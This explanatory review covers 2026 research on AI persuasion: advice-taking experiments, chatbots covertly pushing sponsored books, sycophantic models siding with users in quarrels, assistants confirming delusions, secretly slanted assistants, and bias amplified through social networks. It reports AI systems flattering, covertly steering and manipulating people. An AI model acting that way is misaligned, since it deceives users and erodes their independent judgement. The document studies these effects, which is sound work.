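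For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults through the survey website Prolific and randomly gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people with the AI adviser ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people with a human adviser. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start.

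On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when its record was perfect and 55% when it had been right half the time. The human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adjusted to the AI's record much more than to a person's.

The human advisers were not experts, however. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, and in nearly half of cases they had earlier rejected that answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, and one claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A good record may do little to make people trust an adviser whose explanations make no sense, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow an assistant over their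 doctor.

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with someone, flattery predicted success better than any other tactic, including mathematical arguments and appeals to authority. If the AI's first message flattered the person, the odds that they would switch were about 2.5 times as high. For example, if 60% of people would otherwise have switched, odds 2.5 times as high would mean 79%.

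This does not prove that flattery persuades people. The model may have been more likely to compliment those who already sounded open to its view. The researchers adjusted for how people began the conversation, such as with a disagreement or a question, but did not randomly assign who got flattered.

People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in the subject were not, even though they had done better on the questions beforehand.

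The finding that people failed to learn without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The older sample in the fourth experiment always had feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and few people care deeply about topics like the smoothness of billiard balls. People might be more careful about their savings, or more stubborn about politics. Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of use, when an assistant might contradict itself or get something wrong that the user knows well.

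### Choosing a book with a biased chatbot

Unlike a puzzle, a purchase usually has no right answer that somebody can reveal afterwards, because the buyer never finds out what they would have thought of the alternatives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, telling them they would receive it. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and people would have chosen one about 20% of the time without any promotion.

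Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards everyone said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias.

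| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

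Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-percentage-point gap between the top two rows may be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share to 61.2%, nearly three times the figure for search.

Most people missed it. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured:

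22.3% noticed × 80.1% accuracy ≈ 17.9%

So the low score comes from people who suspected nothing, not from people who suspected the wrong book.

The chatbots' methods help explain this. They praised nearly every sponsored book but seldom invented facts. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, though the chatbots chose their own tactics, so these may not have caused the choices. A customer who reads a lukewarm description of a novel can't tell that the chatbot would have been enthusiastic about it if a different sponsor had paid. The hospital chatbot's cautions about antibiotics were similarly hard to notice because each patient saw only their own conversation.

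### Labels and subtle promotion

One group was warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 pp less than without the labels. Given the margins of error, the labels might have had no effect or might have cut sponsored choices by as much as 12 pp. Either way, they didn't bring the rate back to anywhere near 20%.

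The detection score in this group was only 35.1%, which is strange because the screen showed which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues think people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have felt that disclosed promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

Another group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to hide its intent. This subtle persuasion was less effective than open persuasion and less often detected. It raised the share of sponsored choices by 18.3 percentage points over the search engine, compared with 38.8 points for open persuasion. The detection score was about half as high, and the share of people who reported any bias was 14.6%, compared with 22.3% for open persuasion.

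Even 14.6% may overstate how many people noticed the subtle chatbot's steering. Judging from the search engine's figures, about 12% of its users also reported bias, and most of them named the wrong books. Much of the suspicion about the subtle chatbot may therefore have been ordinary wariness about shopping online.

A seller who wanted as many sales as possible would have no reason to be subtle, because most customers didn't notice open persuasion either. A company that fears exposure would have more reason, since a single customer with a screenshot can start a scandal. These comparisons call for some caution because Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and subtle versions on newly recruited people, two weeks after finishing the others.

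### What people did when they found out

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. If about 35% had kept it at first, roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

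Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That may be true, but participants could not swap their book for another. Someone who kept their book valued it at more than a dollar, but might still have preferred a different one if the chatbot had described them all fairly. Learning about the steering did not show participants what they would have found by searching without it.

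In some ways, the experiment made it easier for the chatbots to steer people, because participants spent none of their own money and a wrong choice had little consequence for them. But it also made steering harder, because the researchers promoted books at random, while an actual advertiser would try to promote a book to people likely to enjoy it.

### An assistant that takes the user's side

People have even less reason to be suspicious when an assistant agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case.

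The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot approved of what some participants had done and disapproved of what the others had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. On a 0–100 scale, these gaps would be about 17 and 8 points.

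The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, probably because they had no memories of their own to compare with the reply. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

People rated the approving replies as better, trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, even though each chatbot's verdict was fixed before it received the story.

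Knowing that advice came from a machine didn't help people resist it either. In one experiment, researchers showed all participants AI-written replies but told half that a person had written them. Those who believed the replies came from AI thought less of them but were no less influenced by them. People had also followed advice they distrusted on the puzzle questions.

### Compared with a friend, or with a neutral reply

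As covered earlier, Tappin objects that these experiments did not compare the flattering chatbot with the spouse or friend people would otherwise turn to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point difference is therefore between approval and disapproval. Approval may have made people more sure of themselves, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both may have happened.

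In a letter to *Science*, Meng also pointed out that humans flatter one another. Meng added that a less flattering assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, according to Simanaitis (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is perfect. People treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each.

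The choice of comparison matters less for whether people notice the flattery. People know that their friends tend to take their side and can allow for it, at least in principle, but they can't do the same with a chatbot they regard as neutral. The adviser had more influence on people who saw it as more objective.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude mentioned earlier, looked at people who had chosen to consult the assistant, unlike the participants in these experiments. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the user would form a false belief, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a personal decision.

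The most common of the three severe risks was a false belief, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had taken on a false belief appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. The second figure also covers conversations with a moderate risk, so it is not a subset of the first. The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own.

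These figures are probably underestimates. The method detects an effect only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and someone who has absorbed a false belief without noticing would not know to mention it. The risks also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

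The ratings are better for judging whether something is rare than for estimating how rare it is. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of them were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, since rating a severe case as moderate would still pass. The small model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The distortion usually arose when a user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a more elaborate version. Invented facts were seldom the cause. Few users checked what Claude told them against anything outside the conversation.

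The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, even though some of these users had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators.

Approval was well below average only where users had apparently acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. For instance, some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote back that "it wasn't me". The contrast fits the experiments on feedback, because a partner can reply furiously within minutes, while a false belief may never be clearly contradicted. But the contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these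 cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly.

### When people can correct an assistant

People rarely get feedback as quick and clear as in the puzzle experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Someone turned down for a job may not know whether the assistant's cover letter hurt their chances or another candidate was stronger.

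Users get the fastest and clearest feedback on narrow technical requests. If a spreadsheet formula is wrong, the user often sees an error within seconds and knows where it came from. Someone who cooks from a bad recipe finds out the same evening. Someone who follows investment advice may wait ten years and still not know whether a poor return came from bad advice or bad luck in the market.

A slight lean is harder to detect than an outright error, even with perfect records. Suppose that a fair assistant would recommend the more expensive of two products half the time, and a biased one does so 55% of the time. The share that a user sees will vary by chance, with a typical error of

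50 pp ÷ √(number of recommendations)

After 100 recommendations, the typical error is 5 percentage points, as large as the bias. It takes about 400 recommendations for the bias to be twice the typical error, which is roughly when researchers start to take a difference seriously. Few people ask an assistant to compare products 400 times, and fewer keep count, but the company that runs the assistant could check for the bias in an afternoon.

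On questions of value, more data might not help at all, because someone who asks whether to forgive a brother or have a third child will not later be told the correct answer. Following the advice can also remove the evidence against it, since a person who decides not to apologise never learns how the apology would have gone.

Users can sometimes check for steering themselves. Someone who has asked about a quarrel could start a new conversation and describe it as the other person would. If the assistant supports both sides, its agreement is no evidence that either is right. This test works for flattery because a flattering assistant agrees with whoever is asking. It would not reveal a constant bias, such as one towards caution or one company's products, because that bias would be the same in both conversations.

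At work, people can probably correct an assistant's code or arithmetic much more easily than its advice about priorities. If the assistant suggests another round of market research and the product then sells well, the manager will be pleased with the advice, although the product might have sold just as well a month earlier without the research. The feedback experiment used puzzles, and nobody has run it on decisions like this, so the comparison is an inference. If it holds, users will be worst at correcting the advice that takes up most of their time.

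## How long the effects last and what repetition does

An assistant's influence may wear off by itself, even if people rarely notice it or correct for it. Few researchers have measured retention, the share of a persuasion effect that remains at a later date, because they have to find the same people again. The longest follow-up so far comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders.

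### Ten months after one conversation

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all their participants back. About two-thirds of those in the three experiments on political opinions (2,782 people) returned and rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The plausible range for AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or about 3% to 25% of the original. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans.

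Participants' opinions still showed an effect ten months later, which makes it less likely that they reported a change only to please the researchers, as sceptics of persuasion experiments sometimes suspect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. They had a reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

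In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. AI's original lead over the canvassers was about 15p, so if a seventh of it had lasted, the remaining lead would have been about 2p. The follow-up could easily have missed a lead that small, because it estimated the remaining lead at 1.4p, with a plausible range from −2.2p to 5.0p. The result therefore doesn't show that the effect on donations fades faster than the effect on opinion.

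### Follow-ups after a few weeks

Earlier follow-ups were shorter, and their results vary widely. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Claude disputed the myth with some of them, others read a textbook passage about it, and the rest chatted with Claude about something unrelated.

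Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a pilot that comes closer to steering. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of an assistant for nine days and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it had been told to, and the other gave both sides. Because both groups had conversations with an assistant, the difference between them measures the effect of the slant.

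The table sets these results beside follow-ups of experiments covered earlier.

| Subject | Source | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | About all |
| Myths about psychology | Corbett and Tangen | 2 months | 55% |
| Social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Social media | Velez and colleagues | 9 weeks | 16% |
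| British political issues | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates | Vargiu and Nai, on Lin's experiments | 1 month | About a third |
| British policies | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 10 months (median) | 14% |

(The figures for psychology and social media come from dividing the later difference between groups by the first one.)

Effects on people's feelings about political opponents seem to fade fastest. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot representing the other party made people 9.75 points warmer towards that party, but most of the change had disappeared a week later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that most of its effects did not last. OpenAI tested voice conversations about party preferences on more than 3,800 people, and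 its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of 0.8% after a week.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that people became more intellectually humble after a reflective dialogue with AI about the limits of their own knowledge, and that the whole increase lasted for two weeks. With 400 participants, though, the estimate is compatible with the increase having shrunk by as much as half or grown by as much as half over that time.

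### Why some effects last longer than others

How long an effect lasts probably depends partly on what people hear after the conversation. Someone who has learned that the 10% figure is a myth will seldom hear anyone defend the figure over the next two months, while an American voter hears the case against the other party almost daily. This might also explain a weaker result on conspiracy theories about an event still in the news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) followed up 872 believers and found that those who had talked to a debunking chatbot believed the theory only about 3 points less than the others, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 6.6 points.

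How long the effect lasts also depends on the question. Eight weeks after the social media pilot, the effect on an index of five questions had shrunk to about a third of its original size. But on one question, people who had used the slanted assistant were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and that difference was still more than half its original size. They may have remembered a claim about the evidence longer than they held the attitude it supported. The lasting difference could also be due to chance, since there were five questions and several surveys.

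An effect can even appear to fade when the people who were persuaded have hardly changed. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, make this point by reanalysing the experiment on psychology myths. Straight after the conversation, belief in the myth averaged 52 out of 100 among people who had discussed it with Claude and 85 in the control group. Two months later the averages were 57 and 75. The gap had narrowed by nearly 15 points:

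14.8 points = 4.8 (rise among people who had discussed the myth) + 10.0 (fall in the control group)

So two-thirds of the apparent fading came from people who had never discussed the myth with Claude. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's most strongly held myth, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one when asked again. Some may also have looked the myth up.

The same check changes how to read a small experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026). They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts the participants had rated above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness about those rated below it. The participants discussed other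 acts with a neutral chatbot. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the acts again.

The effect lasted over those two weeks but did not grow, although Teng and colleagues report that it grew stronger. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, ratings were down 0.50 points right after the conversation and 0.67 points at the follow-up. But ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations were also down, by 0.03 and 0.20 points at those same times. Subtracting these declines leaves a drop of 0.47 points both times.

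A study of 47 people could easily miss a partial fading of the effect. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although the researchers say further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was inconsistent. The result is promising, but it needs repeating with many more people before anyone concludes that a chatbot's influence lasts longer on moral views than on political ones.

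### A simple model of repetition

People use assistants repeatedly, so a new push may arrive before the last one has faded. Suppose that each exposure adds *e* percentage points to someone's opinion, and that a share *r* of whatever has built up survives until the next exposure. After one exposure the total is *e*. After two it is *e* + *re*, and after three it is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. The older a push is, the less of it remains, so the total stops growing once the amount that fades between exposures equals the amount that each exposure adds:

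total × (1 − *r*) = *e*

total = *e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

The ten-month follow-up gives a rough value for *r*. If an effect loses the same proportion every week, and 1.9 of the original 12.9 pp remain after about 43 weeks, then

*r* = (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/43) ≈ 0.956

In other words, 4.4% of the effect disappears each week. Now imagine an assistant that moves its users by only 0.1 pp a week, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. The total would settle at

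0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.956) ≈ 2.3 pp

and would get about nine-tenths of the way there in the first year. A weekly push that nobody could measure would thus have a slightly larger effect than what remains, ten months on, of a conversation with some of the most persuasive AI systems that researchers have tested.

The formula breaks down for large pushes. Over a month, the same rate of fading gives an *r* of about 0.826. A person who had one of the 12.9 pp conversations every month would end up

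12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 pp

from where they started. If they began at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, they would finish at 119. Later conversations on the same subject must therefore have smaller effects than the first, presumably because people have already heard the best arguments and those who were easy to persuade have already moved. Small pushes may shrink with repetition as well, in which case 2.3 pp is too high.

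Effects on opinions don't seem to fade at a steady rate either. An *r* of 0.826 a month would leave 83% of an effect after one month, but in the one-month follow-ups on political subjects, only between a third and 42% remained. Those experiments had different participants and topics, which might explain some of the gap. The social media pilot followed one group throughout, and its effect also dropped quickly at first. It was down to 58% after three weeks and stayed between 35% and 48% from the fifth week to the eighth. By the ninth week it had fallen to 16% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

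The effect of repetition depends heavily on the shape of this curve. If the effect faded steadily from its starting level to the pilot's nine-week figure, the weekly *r* would be about 0.81, and a push of 0.1 pp a week would level off at about 0.5 pp. If instead 85% of each push disappeared within weeks and 15% never did, the permanent part would add up to about 0.8 pp after one year and 3.9 pp after five, and the model sets no limit on its growth. Nobody has followed participants for long enough to know whether any part is permanent.

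Even the pilot's figures apply only to conversations about the subject in question, which participants were paid to have. Nobody has measured *r* for subtler influences, such as a suggested phrase, an edit that makes the text slightly warmer, or a caution attached to one kind of medicine. In the experiments on biased autocomplete, participants answered the surveys straight after writing. The nearest evidence is from the hospital experiment, in which a little under half of the effect on testing may have remained after three to six months, though that result is only suggestive.

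### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues then tested repetition directly. They built their own assistant, with web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The researchers had told it to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

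| Treatment | Shift on a five-point scale | Equivalent on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.05 | About 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.49 | About 12 points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that it was building up.

This is the best evidence against the idea that covert influence accumulates, but it comes from very few repetitions. On average, the assistant argued its side in only 1.2 conversations per person over the whole period, and more than half of the group never had such a conversation. Halfway through, the researchers were worried enough about this that they added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to create more openings.

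They also compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to bring up the subject with people whose conversations suggested few. The first group then had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average and the second had 0.8, but the first group's opinions shifted no more than the second's. Again, the groups differed by only about one brief mention, which is not much to base a conclusion on.

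The effect may have faded within days. Among people who had a conversation with a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was about three times as large as in the whole sample. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was less than twice as large. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small.

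An assistant with a hidden position on one policy can influence users' views of it only when the policy comes up, and economic problems appeared in only 1.8% of conversations on the platform. Requests for practical guidance are far more common. Velez and colleagues' result is good reason to doubt that a company could quietly change millions of people's minds about one policy by altering its chatbot's instructions, but we can learn much less from it about the effect of a slant in everyday advice.

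### What repeated use does to trust and preferences

Other studies from 2026 followed people over days or weeks of use but measured how they felt about AI, not whether their opinions moved toward its answers. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations, some a model given a summary of their answers to a personal questionnaire, and some a model with no information about them.

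Researchers at Google DeepMind set out to study the effects of personalisation, but found that how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. But everyone in the study used a model every day. Without a group that answered the daily questions but had no conversations, it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of thinking about relationships for five days.

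Repeated use may also change whom people turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the same team's shorter experiments, a single five-minute conversation made people more willing to choose AI for emotional support again, even if they had asked for a human and been given AI instead.

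These changes could make later steering more effective, since people who trust an assistant more, or bring it more of their personal decisions, give it more chances to influence them. The evidence is thin. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues' experiment, average trust in their assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The covert arguments then had nearly three times as large an effect on people who trusted the assistant as on people who didn't, but the effects were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

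By the end, participants whose assistant had covertly argued against them trusted it as much as the others did, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They had sent about as many messages as everyone else. The researchers paid all participants for ten conversations a week, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped using it without the payment.

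## Whether small shifts add up across a population

Suppose that a million people each answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each is typically wrong by 10 points. If their mistakes are independent, some aim too high and others too low, and most of the error disappears from the average. What remains is typically

10 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.01 points

Now suppose they all consult an assistant that raises every answer by 0.5 points. Hardly anyone would notice, because their own errors are twenty times as large. But the average also rises by 0.5 points, and it would rise as much with ten million users, because averaging over more people reduces random error but not a shift they all share.

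In practice, people's errors are never independent, because many people read the same news and fall for the same trick questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses the answers of 6,608 people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Three forecasters were all wrong about the same question 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of equal accuracy would have been. Even if the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01, the average of a million answers is typically off by about 1 point, which is more than the assistant's 0.5. So an assistant adds to errors that people already share, and may replace some of them.

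The tournament also hints at where shared errors come from. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than people on different teams, although they may not have joined their teams at random. An assistant is more like a team than like training, because it gives its users information as well as a method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls this a new form of social influence, because many people consult the same source privately.

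### Whether assistants lean the same way

If assistants from different companies leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with nine models, eight of them freely downloadable, from five families. They collected human-written posts from Twitter and single-sentence arguments from the web, covering 13 topics. They asked the models to improve the posts and to turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

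The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 to 1 using five programs that convert text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each program compared the text with typical texts for and against the topic, and the researchers averaged the results, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. The combined score put 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

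The calculation of directional bias excluded texts that had changed sides, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own views. But those texts show the bias most clearly. The table gives the share of texts that changed sides for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the study that is not freely downloadable.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
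|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote a post that scoffed at the idea of a woman over 60 as president into one that celebrated her experience. Some of the apparent reversals will be scoring mistakes, but mistakes alone would be unlikely to lean so heavily in one direction.

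Part of the lean may reflect general enthusiasm rather than politics. Gemma made posts about Hillary Clinton more favourable to her and posts about Donald Trump more favourable to him. But when the researchers told Gemma that it held liberal views, its edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump, so the scores also respond to political content. The opinions models state when asked correlate only moderately with how they edit (0.41). For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

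Other researchers have found similar agreement between different companies' models. *IssueBench* (2025) had eight models from four families write about 212 political issues, using a thousand differently worded requests for each. On a scale where 0 means two models take each position equally often and 1 means their positions never overlap, the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Qwen, the only family from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China's political system. These models are about two years old, but the agreement was still present in mid-2025.

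*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. No two models significantly distorted raters' impressions of the writers in opposite directions on any measure.

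One of those distortions, however, doesn't push everyone in the same direction. The AI versions made writers' opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. If supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme, the average opinion may not change, but readers may conclude that the country is more divided than it is.

### How a push could spread through a network

People read edited posts, adjust their opinions and write posts of their own, which the assistant edits again. To work out where this leads, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, everybody's opinion becomes a mixture of the opinion they started with and what their contacts seem to think:

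new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' posts

Here λ (lambda) is *stubbornness*, the weight that people give to their starting opinion. A person with a λ of 1 never changes their mind, and a person with a λ of 0 adopts the average of what they read. The average can weight some contacts more than others.

The assistant comes in between what contacts think and what they appear to think:

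opinion in the post = *m* × writer's opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The assistant's *neutral point*, ν (nu), is the one opinion that it passes on unchanged. The assistant moves every other opinion a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards ν. If *m* is 0.9, each post moves a tenth of the way from the writer's opinion to ν.

Take a population whose average opinion is 0.45 and an assistant with *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. Editing everyone's posts once shifts the average opinion in them by

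0.1 × (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.035

or 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They prove that the population's average opinion eventually shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off bias | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Amplification factor | 0.7 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.89 | 0.4 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.63 |
| Final shift in average opinion | 0.066 | 0.022 |

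With a stubbornness of 0.3, the network nearly doubles the push of 0.035. In the first round, people take on 70% of it, a shift of about 0.025. In the second, they write posts from their new opinions, the assistant edits those too, and the shift grows to 0.040. It reaches 0.050 in the third round and levels off at 0.066. The arithmetic is the same as for one person who gets a small push every week, except that other people's posts also help carry each push into the next round.

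With a stubbornness of 0.6, people discount so much of what they read that the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. At this strength of pull, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the values of λ for their simulations and did not estimate them from users' behaviour, so the model doesn't show whether a real network is above or below that threshold.

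The formula also holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, the assistant edits every post, and each person has the same total influence on others. The last condition would hold in a network of friends who influence each other equally, but not in one with celebrities.

### The largest simulated effect

The researchers relaxed these conditions in simulations on real networks, including a section of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line pull with edits that Gemma had made, let stubbornness vary between users, and had only some users adopt the assistant. The average opinion moved in the direction of the assistant's bias, and moved further when users were less stubborn. On abortion, with 60% of users adopting the assistant, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

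The factor of 8.9 is the maximum across many combinations of settings. In the simple formula, the amplification factor cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less. People would have to give about nine-tenths of the weight to what they read on the network and the rest to what they thought before. Few people give that much weight to what they read on a subject like abortion. The simulations are better evidence that a network could double a small bias than that it could multiply one by nine.

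### How one instruction changed the lean on X

The audit of X's "Explain this post" feature, mentioned earlier, shows how a platform can choose which way its AI pushes users. The feature has Grok list three short claims that put a post in context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-life and half pro-choice. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified the resulting 1,170 claims as for abortion, against it or neutral.

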